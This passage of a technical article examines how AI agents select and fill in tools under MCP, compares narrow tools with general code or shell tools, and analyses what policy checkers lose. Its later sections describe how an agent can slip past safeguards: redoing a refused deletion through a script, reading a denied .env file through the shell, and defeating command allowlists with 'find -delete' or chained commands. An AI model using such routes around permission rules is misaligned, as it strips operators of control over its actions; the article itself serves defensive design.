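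Some tool descriptions are wrong. Wang and colleagues found 3,449 servers that gave an incorrect meaning for a parameter. When they varied descriptions in controlled tests, stating what the tool was for had the largest effect on selection (11.6%), followed by accuracy (8.8%).

Hasan and colleagues also tested whether better tool descriptions help agents finish real work. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the descriptions for MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six areas, including finance and web search. They first ran the tools and recorded what happened so that the examples and limits in the new descriptions would be realistic. They then tested four models.

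| Model | Tasks completed, original descriptions | Tasks completed, rewritten descriptions | Steps per task, original | Steps per task, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 percentage points, and the median number of steps rose by 67%. Hasan and colleagues also report that results got worse in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and subject area (16.67%).

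The increase in steps is less certain than the gain in success. To save money, Hasan and colleagues took the original scores for the first three models from the benchmark's published results, so other differences in the set-up may have affected the comparison. They ran Qwen3-Next-80B themselves with both sets of descriptions. With the rewritten descriptions, it completed 49 tasks instead of 36 and took about a quarter fewer steps. Because its context window was smaller, this model received shorter rewrites than the others, without examples or explanations of the arguments. The shorter text may explain why it took fewer steps.

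Longer descriptions were not always better. In finance, GPT-4.1 completed 40% of tasks with the original descriptions and 57.5% with the full rewrites, but 67.5% when it saw only each tool's purpose and advice on using it. The advice included a warning to set the end date of a share-price request one day late, because the tool otherwise leaves out the last day. The full rewrites also had a section on limits, whose vague remarks about an apparent contradiction may have confused the model. For location tasks, the same model did best with the full text. A developer who rewrites descriptions would therefore need to test them on the agent's own tasks, and an automatic rewrite that only lengthens every definition could use more tokens without improving results.

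### Valid but wrong arguments

A model can also choose the right tool but fill it in badly because the tool's description is poor. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a Yahoo Finance tool for historical share prices. Its description called for either `period` or "start and end", without naming the date arguments or specifying a format. When a user asked about a particular month, the model used `period` and fetched several years of prices. A revised description named `start_date` and `end_date` and specified the format yyyy-mm-dd. The model then requested only the dates it needed.

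Forcing a model to follow the schema doesn't prevent such mistakes, because the original call was valid. Besides the date format, the schema for Anthropic's support-ticket tool doesn't specify whether a reporter's ID should be "USR-12345" or "12345", or when to fill in the optional contact details nested inside the reporter field.

Anthropic's solution is to put sample calls in the tool's definition, and it gives three for the ticket tool. A critical bug report has full contact details and an urgent escalation, a feature request has only the reporter's name and ID, and a request to update documentation has only a title. A model can infer from these which formats to use and that only serious problems need escalation. In Anthropic's internal tests, sample calls raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%, although the company doesn't say how many cases it tested.

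Hasan and colleagues' result on examples may not conflict with Anthropic's, because the two tests measured different things. Anthropic tested whether the model filled in difficult arguments correctly, while Hasan and colleagues tested whether it completed whole tasks, many of which could fail for other reasons. Their samples were also small. Removing the examples lowered GPT-4.1's success on location tasks from 31% to 26.7%, a difference that could be real even though the test couldn't distinguish it from chance. OpenAI warns that examples may hurt the performance of reasoning models. A server's author usually doesn't know which model will read the definition, so no single choice is likely to suit every model.

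Nested arguments are another possible source of errors. In its survey, Microsoft found one tool with arguments nested 20 levels deep. It also cites a test by Composio, a company that hosts MCP servers, in which flattening the arguments improved performance by 47%. But most tools in the survey had a flat list of arguments, so deep nesting can explain only a small share of mistakes.

More often, models struggle to work out what value the user wants. Shen and colleagues sorted the arguments in their benchmark by where the value came from. Some values were in the conversation word for word, and others needed a small conversion, such as turning "upcoming week" into seven days. The largest models handled these two groups about equally well. They did worst when the user had never mentioned a value and they should have used the tool's default, often making up a plausible value instead. The models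 also tended to shorten or corrupt long values such as web addresses.

The request to delete the old-shop record leaves a similar gap. The engineer never said it was an A record, so the agent has to look up the type or guess. If it guesses wrong, the call may find nothing or delete a different record with the same name.

Similar distractors make argument errors more common as well. Shen and colleagues scored arguments with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and incorrect values. On tasks where the model chose the right tool, it scored 29.9 when it saw only one tool. Four random distractors lowered the score to 28.3, and four similar ones lowered it to 22.6. The model may have mixed up details from different tools, though the experiment can't show this directly.

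These scores are all low because the tasks depend heavily on memory. In a separate test, F1 rose from about 31 to 54 when the model received exactly the right memories instead of having to search for them. Many values were still wrong, but an agent should do much better when the user states the details in the request.

### Making no call

A model may also call no tool even when the right one is available, and at Alibaba Cloud this happened more often when the list of tools was long. Li and colleagues compare this failure to the tendency of language models to overlook information in the middle of a long text. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may also make no call if the right tool's description is too vague to match the request, and may choose the wrong tool if another tool's description is so general that it seems to match every request.

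The length of the tool list can't be the only cause, because some failures occur with just one tool on the list. In Shen and colleagues' test, the model failed to select the tool in 5.5% of tasks in the one-tool condition. With no other tool to choose, it must have made no usable call in those cases.

However, declining to call a tool is sometimes the right decision. When Choi and colleagues removed the right tools and left five distractors, GPT-5 called a tool on only 0.3% of the questions and still answered 99% correctly. Llama 3 8B called one on 93% of the questions and got 8% right overall. Training a model to make more calls could reduce the failures at Alibaba Cloud, but it could make a model such as Llama even worse when the right tool is missing. Tests that always include the right tool can't measure whether a model declines when it should.

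### How errors build up over a task

The estimate of how often an agent would finish a ten-round task assumes that each call is correct with probability *p* and that a mistake in one call doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance of getting all *n* calls right is then *pⁿ*. At 95% accuracy per call, this gives the earlier figure of about 60% for ten calls, while 98% accuracy gives about 82%. For twenty calls, the chances are about 36% and 67%.

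ToolMATH offers a rough check on this formula because Choi and colleagues recorded how many dependent steps each problem required. GPT-4o-mini answered 88% of two-step problems correctly when it had only the right tools, which corresponds to about 93.8% accuracy per step. The table compares the formula's predictions for longer problems at that rate with the model's actual scores.

| Dependent steps | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy, right tools only | Actual accuracy, no tools |
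|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 4 | 77% | 83% | 86% |
| 5 | 73% | 72% | 68% |
| 6 | 68% | 60% | 45% |

The prediction is fairly close up to five steps and too optimistic at six. But over most of this range, the model did about as well with no tools at all. Much of the decline therefore comes from harder mathematics, and the table can't show how much tool errors add. (The scores are also well above the model's 57.9% for the whole benchmark, so they probably come from a smaller and easier set of questions.)

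The formula is too pessimistic for an agent that can recover from mistakes. If a server rejects a badly formatted date and explains why, the model can correct the date and try again. An agent with 95% accuracy per call that repaired half of its errors would effectively have 97.5% accuracy. Its chance of completing ten calls correctly would rise from 60% to about 78%.

To do this, the agent needs to know that something went wrong. MCP has a flag for reporting errors, but Microsoft found that many servers don't use it properly. In its survey, GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of the 5,983 tool results without the flag (59%) as describing an error. The rate is probably lower in normal use, since Microsoft ran automated tests without the logins that many servers need. Still, some of the messages would be little help to any agent. One search tool returned only "error: job", and another returned an instruction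 to retry with "0 or fewer IDs".

Errors may also cluster in particular tasks, which is another reason the formula can be too pessimistic. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in twenty, gets every call in it wrong, and makes no mistakes in the rest. Its average accuracy per call is 95%, but it completes 95% of ten-call tasks instead of the 60% the formula predicts. Real agents probably fall between this extreme and fully independent errors. When Choi and colleagues examined failed attempts by hand, they found that choosing the wrong tool went along with a wider range of other errors once distractors were present.

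The hardest mistakes to recover from are wrong calls that succeed. If the domain agent deletes `shop` instead of `old-shop`, the server confirms the deletion, and the model sees no error that would prompt it to try again. The agent could notice the mistake by listing the remaining records, but it could restore the record only if it had saved the contents beforehand. This is one reason some developers hide a risky tool from the agent until it has done the necessary checks.

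## Why do developers replace many tools with one general tool?

Developers replace many narrow tools with one general tool because its definition takes up only a few hundred tokens however many operations it covers, and because they don't have to rewrite it when a company adds a product. Companies that offer general tools also say that models use them more accurately. The evidence is mixed, partly because many experiments simultaneously change how a model makes calls and how many tools it sees.

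### Three degrees of generality

General tools differ in how much they leave to the model. A merged tool covers several operations and has an argument that names the one to run, chosen from a fixed list. A pass-through tool sends a request to any endpoint of a service, an endpoint being a web address where software can ask for a particular operation. An interpreter runs whatever code or shell commands the model writes. (A shell is a program that carries out typed commands, and Bash is a common one.) The domain agent could delete the old-shop record with any of them:

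| Tool | What the model writes | What the definition limits |
|---|---|---|
| Merged tool | The action `delete`, plus the zone, name and type | The list of actions |
| Pass-through tool | `DELETE /zones/{zone}/dns_records/{record}` | The service that receives the request |
| Interpreter | A script or command that deletes the record | Only that the input is text |

Each step down the table replaces more definitions and leaves a checker with less to read. A developer could keep the arguments of a merged tool strict by specifying the right ones for every action, but the merged definition would then be almost as long as the separate ones it replaced.

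Programmatic tool calling resembles an interpreter but keeps the narrow tools. The model writes code that can act on the outside world only by calling functions that match the catalogue's tools one for one. A script could call `delete_dns_record`, which still takes a zone, a name and a type, but could not make a request for which no tool exists. Several of the main experiments test this arrangement, so their results may not hold for a pass-through tool or an open shell.

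### Cloudflare's two tools

Cloudflare's programming interface has more than 2,500 endpoints, for domain records, firewalls, file storage and many other products. The company first built a separate MCP server for each product, with a fixed set of tools. According to Carey, in *Code Mode*, no collection of servers maintained by hand could keep up with an interface that large. Cloudflare then launched one server for the whole interface, with two tools:

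```json
[
  {
    "name": "search",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "required": ["code"],
      "properties": {
        "code": {
          "description": "JavaScript async arrow function to search the OpenAPI spec",
          "type": "string"
        }
      }
    },
    "description": "Search the Cloudflare OpenAPI spec. All $refs are pre-resolved inline."
  },
  {
    "name": "execute",
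    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "required": ["code"],
      "properties": {
        "code": {
          "description": "JavaScript async arrow function to execute",
          "type": "string"
        }
      }
    },
    "description": "Execute JavaScript code against the Cloudflare API."
  }
]
```

Each tool takes one argument, a string of JavaScript. The model uses `search` to run code over the interface's OpenAPI description. The description stays on Cloudflare's side, and the model receives only the matches. Code that the model passes to `execute` can send requests to the endpoints it found.

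Carey gives the example of a user who asks an agent to protect a website from DDoS attacks, in which attackers flood a site with traffic. The agent first reads Cloudflare's documentation to find which products would help. It then searches the 2,500 endpoints to narrow them to ten, and searches again for the permitted values for one of them. Finally, it uses `execute` once to list the site's sets of rules and once to fetch the details of two. That makes four tool calls, not counting the documentation, which came from another source. Cloudflare has since added a third tool, `docs`, for searching the documentation.

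Inside `execute`, the code sends its requests through a function called `cloudflare.request()`, which takes a method and a path. Cloudflare has in effect put a pass-through tool inside an interpreter. The domain agent could use it to find the old-shop record and delete it in a single call:

```javascript
async () => {
  const found = await cloudflare.request({
    method: "GET",
    path: `/zones/${testZone}/dns_records?name=old-shop.test.example.com`
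  });
  const record = found.result[0];
  return cloudflare.request({
    method: "DELETE",
    path: `/zones/${testZone}/dns_records/${record.id}`
  });
}
```

Cloudflare compares the size of these definitions with two versions that have one tool per endpoint:

| Version | Tools | Tokens of definitions |
|---|---|---|
| One tool per endpoint, full schemas | 2,594 | about 1,170,000 |
| One tool per endpoint, required arguments only | 2,594 | about 244,000 |
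| `search` and `execute` | 2 | about 1,000 |

The company advertises a saving of 99.9%, the difference between the first and last rows. A developer could already remove 79% of the text by leaving out the optional arguments, but the agent could then no longer use them. Compared with that shorter version, the two general tools still save 99.6%. The shorter version would overflow a 200,000-token window and fill about a quarter of a one-million-token window, so it would not be a practical default for most agents.

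These figures cover only the definitions. The model also uses tokens to write the code and read the search results, and the number depends on the task. For a small job such as deleting one record, searching for the endpoints first could easily use more tokens than the three narrow definitions.

Cloudflare also saves a good deal of work. When it adds a product, the same two tools can find and call the new endpoints, so nobody has to write a new tool definition. Unlike the teams that kept adding tools to Prime Video's shared server, a team at Cloudflare can add fifty endpoints without changing what any agent sees at the start of a conversation.

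### Software that lets the developer choose

CAP, SAP's framework for building business applications, can turn an application into an MCP server. The `per_action_tool` setting determines whether each action gets its own tool. In *Balancing context size and callable tool metadata with CAP's MCP adapter*, Adams (2026) tries both options on a sample bookshop with two actions, `submitOrder` and `stockValue`.

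The setting is off by default. The server then offers three tools: `describe` explains the application's data and actions, `query` reads data, and `call` runs an action. The important part of the schema for `call` is short:

```json
"action":     { "type": "string", "enum": ["submitOrder", "stockValue"] },
"parameters": { "type": "object", "properties": {}, "additionalProperties": {} }
```

This is a merged tool. The model can choose only one of the two actions, but the `parameters` object accepts anything. The schema leaves out the book ID and quantity that an order needs, as well as the developer's descriptions of the two actions, so the model has to call `describe` before it can place an order correctly. If the developer turns the setting on, the server lists a separate tool for each action.

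Merging an application's actions into one tool adds an extra step and saves very little text if there are only two actions, though it would save much more with a hundred. SAP's default suits the larger application, and a developer with a small one may never notice the better option.

Cloudflare's *Context optimization for MCP server portals* (2026) describes a similar choice for the company's gateway. A developer can turn on either of two options by adding a few words to the gateway's address. The first keeps every tool's name in the model's context and supplies the full definition on request, which cuts token use by up to a factor of five. The second replaces all the tools in the context with a search tool and an `execute` tool, which together use a small, fixed number of tokens. This `execute` tool runs the tools that the servers already offer, so it is closer to programmatic tool calling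 than to the pass-through design of Cloudflare's own server.

### Fewer steps through the model

With structured calls, every tool result goes into the context window along with the tool definitions, even if the model only needs to copy the result into the next call. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent that downloads the transcript of a sales meeting and attaches it to a customer's record. The transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A script can move the text directly from one tool to the other.

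The saving is larger when a job repeats the same operation. In another of Anthropic's examples, a manager asks which members of a 20-person team went over their travel budget. An agent using structured calls would look up each person's expenses, read more than 2,000 items and add them up itself. An agent using programmatic tool calling can write a loop that does the sums and returns only the two or three names to the model. Anthropic reports that this method cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose by less, from 25.6% to 28.5% on one internal test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark.

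Skipping a pass through the model also removes a chance for it to notice a mistake. The script for the old-shop record deletes the first match without showing it to the model. If the search returned two records with that name, an agent working step by step could stop and ask which one the engineer meant. Anthropic advises against programmatic tool calling when the model should reason about all the intermediate results. In its *Code Mode* documentation, updated in August 2026, Cloudflare recommends direct calls for simple tasks with a small, known set of tools and still labels the code version experimental.

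Developers also turn to code because models are good at writing it. In *Code Mode*, an earlier Cloudflare post with the same main title as Carey's, Varda and Pai point out that models have seen code from millions of real projects, while most of the tool calls they have seen are artificial examples that AI companies made for training. They suggest that this is why agents can handle more tools, and more complicated ones, when the tools look like an ordinary programming library. The explanation is plausible, but they publish no measurements to support it.

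A general tool does not always reduce costs. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compared agents doing the same six-step task on a GitHub repository, using either GitHub's MCP server, with 44 tools, or a shell with GitHub's command-line program. In 13 matched pairs, the MCP version cost from 0.43 to 29 times as much as the shell version. The program that ran the agent mattered more. Two minimal programs with no MCP support were 5 to 28 times cheaper than five fuller ones, even when all seven used only the shell. A company that switches to a general tool and changes its agent software at the same time could easily attribute any savings to the wrong change.

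### Does code make agents more accurate?

Patel and colleagues ran the comparison with the most models; their flooding test with 128 definitions was a side experiment. In the main test, 14 models answered 309 questions from the Berkeley leaderboard, once with structured calls and once by writing a Python script. Ten models scored higher with code, one scored the same, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini each lost between 20 and 27 points. Those losses lowered the overall average slightly, from 78.6% with structured calls to 77.0% with code. The three models often wrote the characters `\n` where a script needs a real line break, which made any longer script crash. Without these three models, the average rises from 78.0% with structured calls to 82.3% with code.

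GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra improved the most with code, by 10.6 points each, from 72.2% to 82.8% and from 73.5% to 84.1%. Their scores with structured calls had been well below GPT-4o's 81.9%, so code may mainly have made up for their weakness in the usual format.

Patel and colleagues kept a typed function for every tool, so their test did not measure the effect of replacing a catalogue with an open request. The functions also just returned their arguments instead of doing real work. On a separate set of 52 tasks with chains of 2 to 20 calls, where code ought to help most, six models did better with code, seven did worse and one did the same. Models usually finished those tasks faster with code. Code also helped when a task needed very many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 100% with up to 70 simultaneous structured calls, 75% with 72 and zero with 100, but it still scored 100% with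 100 calls when it wrote scripts.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which normally have specialised tools for jobs such as editing files. They ran each agent with its normal tools, with a shell and a few tools for reading files, and with only an interpreter called `execute_code`. The agents did 93 computing tasks and 100 repairs to real software, three times each. The table compares the interpreter with the cheaper of the other two set-ups.

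| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computing | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% |
| Repairs | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% |
| Repairs | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

The interpreter was cheaper in three of the four settings, but only the two largest savings were statistically significant, and no change in pass rate was. On the repairs, Codex saved money by combining several operations in one script and by trimming long outputs before reading them. Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, and its output grew by 40%. Most of its extra cost came from tasks that at least one set-up failed to solve reliably. On the tasks that all three solved, its cost rose by only 4.1%.

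Neither agent started with a long catalogue, so this experiment can't show what happens when an interpreter replaces hundreds of tools. It does suggest that a model that already uses its tools well won't solve many more problems if it can call them from code.

Agents gained much more on the office and entertainment tasks in *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner, each with 25 to 33 narrow tools. An agent passes a task only if it leaves the database in exactly the right state. Zheng and colleagues added one more tool, `exec_code`, which runs Python that can call the same narrow tools but can't reach the database directly.

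All 11 models did better with it. The average success rate rose from 54.6% to 63.9%, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 68.8% to 81.1%. Separate tool calls fell from about 60 per task to 16, and turns fell from 15 to 10. The gain was largest (10.6 points) for tasks that involved filtering data by several conditions, and smallest (7.6 points) for tasks that depended on exact limits, such as whether a room was large enough. Code can go through a long list without missing anything, but the model still has to decide what to look for.

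### Is the shorter list what helps?

The agents in E-Bench kept all their narrow tools when they received `exec_code`, so their visible list grew by one tool, and their improvement can't have come from having fewer tools to choose from. Two other experiments also make it possible to separate the effect of a shorter list from the effect of code.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested three open-weight models on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools, and fixed the main hypotheses and analysis before the final runs. Each model worked in four setups. In two, it made structured calls, either with every tool in view or with a few picked by a small selection model (2.6 on average). In the other two, it wrote code, either after searching for tools itself or with tools preselected in the same way. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

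| Model | Structured calls, all tools | Structured calls, selected tools | Code, own search | Code, selected tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 82.4% | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 86.6% | 89.1% | 93.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% | 56.3% | 55.5% | 67.2% |

Cutting the list from 42 tools to about three did not help Qwen or Gemma when they made structured calls. Switching to code with the same short list raised their success by 16 and 7 points respectively. Nemotron, by far the weakest of the three, gained 20 points from the shorter list and another 11 from code. The smaller differences are uncertain because the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates. When Rai allowed for this, the advantage of code with a short list remained significant only for Qwen, on a combined score for success, tokens and time.

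Code used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than structured calls with every tool in view, but its success depended largely on notes Rai had written about what each tool returns. When Rai removed the notes, Gemma's success rate with code fell from 89.1% to 66.4% and Nemotron's from 55.5% to 16.0%, both well below their results with structured calls. Qwen's hardly changed. A model that makes one call at a time can check each result before choosing the next step, but a model writing a script needs information in advance about whether a tool returns a list or a single record. A team that moves to code may therefore have to write more about each tool, even if the model reads less of it at a time.

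Rai also added unrelated tools to the catalogue, though with only ten tasks and one model. With 200 tools, Qwen completed eight tasks using structured calls and all ten using code, which took about a twentieth of the tokens. With 2,000 tools, the definitions no longer fitted in the context window, and Qwen completed none of the tasks using structured calls but nine using code. A developer with a catalogue of that size has to keep most of the definitions out of the context window, whether through code or through the tool search that Anthropic and others offer.

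*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, found that an open shell did much better than narrow tools. Its two benchmarks were TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm, and APEX-Agents, which has tasks from banking, consulting and law. The scores include partial credit.

| Benchmark | Model | Narrow tools | Code calling narrow tools | Shell only | Shell and narrow tools |
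|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% | 67.2% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| APEX-Agents | Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 48.5% | 47.2% |
| APEX-Agents | GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 45.5% |

Agents with only the shell scored 22 to 25 points higher than agents with the narrow tools at the software firm and 5 to 7 points higher on the professional tasks, and they used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. The shorter tool list is unlikely to be the reason, though. In the last column, agents at the software firm had 60 narrow tools in addition to the shell, and they scored about the same as with the shell alone. If a long list hurt their performance, their scores should have dropped.

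The agents probably did better because the shell let them do more. TheAgentCompany had no catalogue of narrow tools, so Mak and colleagues wrote the 60 themselves, and an agent without a shell could do only what the team had thought to include. An agent with a shell could run programs and combine commands in ways no one had planned. Writing code that could call only the narrow tools clearly improved results in just one of the four cases. The gains in E-Bench were large by contrast, perhaps because its tasks involved more bulk work on data that the tools could already reach.

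The difficulty of picking from a long list therefore explains only part of the move to general tools. It is a good reason to switch for developers who use a small model or have many hundreds of tools. With a capable model and a few dozen tools, most of the measured improvement comes from loops, filtering and freedom of action, and developers can get loops and filtering by adding code execution while keeping the narrow tools. Lower cost and less maintenance are stronger motives for a company like Cloudflare, whose full catalogue would not fit in a million-token context window.

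A model with a general tool still has to choose among many options. An agent with `search` and `execute`, for example, must pick the right endpoint from more than 2,500 and fill in the path correctly.

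## What does a checker lose when one tool can do almost anything?

Suppose the company replaces the domain agent's three tools with a single tool, `execute`, whose only argument is a string of JavaScript. An engineer again asks the agent to delete the old-shop record from the test zone. With the narrow tools, the model's request contained this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_dns_record",
  "input": {
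    "zone": "test.example.com",
    "name": "old-shop",
    "record_type": "A"
  }
}
```

The new request has the same outer form, but all the details are inside the string:

```json
{
  "name": "execute",
  "input": {
    "code": "async () => { const found = await cloudflare.request({ ... }); ... }"
  }
}
```

Both requests delete the same record, but the second is much harder to assess before it runs.

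| | Three narrow tools | One `execute` tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `delete_dns_record` | `execute`, whatever the job |
| Arguments | A zone and a record type from fixed lists, and the record's name | A string that can hold any script |
| What a person must approve | "Delete, test.example.com, old-shop, A" | Ten or more lines of code |
| What the log records | Each operation with its arguments | The script and whatever it returned |

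The rule "delete only in the test zone" applies to requests named `delete_dns_record` and checks their `zone` field. Requests no longer have that name or field, so the rule never matches. A gateway that reads the headers in the July 2026 version of MCP has the same problem. The tool-name header always contains `execute`, and there is no `zone` argument to copy into a second header. A checker that inspects only the outer call can only allow every script or refuse every script.

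The engineer who approves the call also has a harder job, because they must be able to read JavaScript and find out what each variable contains. The log becomes less useful too. If records disappear from the customers' zone, an investigator can filter the old log for deletions in that zone, but the new log has only one entry per script, and a script with a loop could have deleted one record or five hundred.

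### Searching the code for forbidden operations

The developer could have the checker search each script for the word `DELETE`. That would find the deletion of old-shop, but it wouldn't always show which zone a script affects. Suppose the engineer asks the agent to clear out leftover old-shop records, meaning those in the test zone, and the model writes this:

```javascript
async () => {
  const zones = await cloudflare.request({ method: "GET", path: "/zones" });
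  for (const zone of zones.result) {
    const found = await cloudflare.request({
      method: "GET",
      path: `/zones/${zone.id}/dns_records?name=old-shop.${zone.name}`
    });
    for (const record of found.result) {
      await cloudflare.request({
        method: "DELETE",
        path: `/zones/${zone.id}/dns_records/${record.id}`
      });
    }
  }
}
```

The script doesn't name either zone. When it runs, it gets the list of zones from the server and deletes any old-shop record it finds in either one. The checker can't determine from the script's text alone which zones it will change, and no method can work out from the text of every possible program which requests it will make. The checker could refuse every script whose effects it can't determine, but it would then refuse many harmless ones.

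The rule would also have to cover more than deleting single records, because an agent with Cloudflare's full interface could remove the customers' records by deleting their whole zone.

Checking shell commands by their text is no easier. In a teaching example from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, the checker allows a command if it starts with one of twelve approved words or phrases. One is `find`, presumably because people mostly use it to look for files, but a `find` command that ends in `-delete` removes every file it matches. Another is `echo`, which only prints text, but a semicolon after it can be followed by a different command.

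Even a checker that understood every command would need to know what earlier commands had done. According to Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the application keeps one shell session open, so the working directory, variables and files carry over from one command to the next. The effect of `./cleanup.sh` depends on what an earlier command wrote to that file. An older version of Anthropic's guide recommends keeping an audit trail of commands, but an entry for `./cleanup.sh` wouldn't show what the file contained at the time.

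### A general tool beside the narrow ones

The company might keep its three narrow tools for routine work and add `execute` for unusual jobs. The checker could still read most requests, but its rule would no longer protect the customers' zone. If it refused a `delete_dns_record` call, the model could make the same deletion with a script. The model could do this without intending to evade the rule, since developers often want it to try another route after a call fails.

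Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has this combination of tools. According to a University of Vermont guide, it can reach a user's files in two ways. It can use built-in tools for reading, editing and searching, which the application's own permission rules control. It can also use a shell, and the operating system controls file access by the shell and any program it starts.

Freitag, a developer, gives the example of a rule that denies access to `.env` files, which often hold passwords. The rule blocked the file-reading tool and a few other built-in tools, but the agent could still ask to print the same file with the shell. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most shell commands, so the user could refuse. But it no longer asks if the user has approved the shell as a whole, which Anthropic's permission rules allow with the single word `Bash`.

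A developer who adds a general tool therefore also has to apply each existing rule to the new tool, or remove the access that would let it break the rule.

### Checking the calls inside the code

Anthropic's version of programmatic tool calling lets the checker do its work one level further in. The outer request still contains only a string of code. But when the script calls one of the developer's tools, it pauses, and the application receives a separate request in the format that Anthropic uses for ordinary calls. For the domain agent, it would look like this:

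```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_xyz",
  "name": "delete_dns_record",
  "input": {
    "zone": "test.example.com",
    "name": "old-shop",
    "record_type": "A"
  },
  "caller": {
    "type": "code_execution_20250825",
    "tool_id": "srvtoolu_abc"
  }
}
```

The original rule works on this request unchanged. If a script tries to delete 200 records, the checker receives 200 requests, each linked to the script by its `caller` field. A script can call a tool only if the developer has listed code execution in the tool's `allowed_callers` setting, so the company could let scripts read records but require a direct call for each deletion.

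Two weaknesses remain. Strict mode controls the text that a model writes, but a script may not compute its arguments until it runs, so the application has to validate them when they arrive. A refusal can also leave a job half done. A model making one call at a time receives the refusal before it chooses the next step, but a script may keep running unless the model included instructions for handling a refusal.

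Cloudflare's `execute` has no separate function for each operation, but its scripts run in an isolated environment that blocks direct outbound connections by default, according to Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns*. They can reach the interface only through a request function that belongs to the host, the software that runs them. The host receives the method and path of every request and adds the credential, which the script never holds. The guide warns, "Code execution does not replace authorization," and tells developers to put permission checks and any required approvals in the host's function or in the tools behind it.

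For the domain agent, the host could allow three kinds of request and refuse all others:

| Method | Path | Permitted zones |
|---|---|---|
| `GET` | `/zones/{zone}/dns_records` | Both |
| `POST` | `/zones/{zone}/dns_records` | Both |
| `DELETE` | `/zones/{zone}/dns_records/{record}` | Test zone only |

This is an enumerated action space again, with the same three operations as the original tools. The list takes up no space in the context window because the host keeps it. The script that looped over both zones would fail at its first line, since the list doesn't permit a request for all zones. Even if the list permitted that request, the host would refuse any deletion in the customers' zone.

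The company would have to maintain this list, which brings back some of the work a general tool was supposed to save. If Cloudflare added a product, the agent could find the new endpoints but couldn't use them until someone permitted them. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a company that wants its agent to use only a small part of a large interface.

A method and path also contain less information than a typed call. The path for a deletion identifies the zone and the record by IDs made of long strings of letters and digits, so a person asked to approve it couldn't tell which record would be deleted. The host could look up the record's name and type first, but a developer would have to write that step. Some interfaces put the important details in the body of the request instead. Carey mentions that Cloudflare's server also supports an analytics interface that uses GraphQL, a query language.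 GraphQL clients typically send every query to the same address, so a checker has to read the body to tell one query from another.

A checker can inspect much less when the tool is a shell with broad credentials. A command can start other programs, and each can contact any service the credentials unlock without going through a shared request function. Carey says a shell has a much broader attack surface than Cloudflare's isolated environment. A developer could force the shell's traffic through a checking service, but that would amount to building the missing request function.

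*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that a rule is most effective when it is checked at an interface that shows what an action means. Its example is agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing. A rule about individual clicks makes little sense, because the same click can do different things on different pages. But whatever the agent clicks, the browser sends web requests that describe the action in terms a rule can use.

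Christodorescu and colleagues also discuss systems that analyse a model's code before running it. Those systems assume that the code calls tools with clear meanings. Programmatic tool calling would restore little of what the checker loses if the functions were as vague as `run_query(text)`, because the inner calls would be hard to check for the same reason as the outer one.

### Can sandboxes and credentials do the job instead?

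There is a good argument for relying less on tool lists and more on limits outside the agent. A tool's name and schema don't show what the code behind it has permission to do. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of a tool meant only to read a database. If the tool connects through an account that can also change and delete data, a flaw in the tool could expose all of those permissions. A read-only account prevents such changes and deletions whatever the tool's code does.

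A sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses that a program can reach, has a similar advantage. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe its limits as holding even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. Anthropic enforces Claude Code's sandbox with operating system features, and every program that a shell command starts inherits the same limits. These limits apply however the model words the command, so the tricks that defeat a list of approved words don't work.

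A credential could well enforce the domain agent's most important rule better than a checker. If the agent's access token works only in the test zone, the domain provider will refuse every attempt to change the customers' records, whether it comes from a narrow tool, a script or a shell. Cloudflare's server supports such limits. Carey says it reduces the agent's token to the permissions the user approves when connecting.

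But suppose the agent has to create records in both zones and delete them only in the test zone. If the provider offers a single "edit" permission for each zone, no token can express that rule. Claude Code's built-in network filter is less precise still. It allows or blocks traffic by the name of the host and doesn't decrypt the contents, so it can't distinguish a request to read a record from a request to delete one at the same address. (Users who need more can install their own filter that inspects encrypted traffic.)

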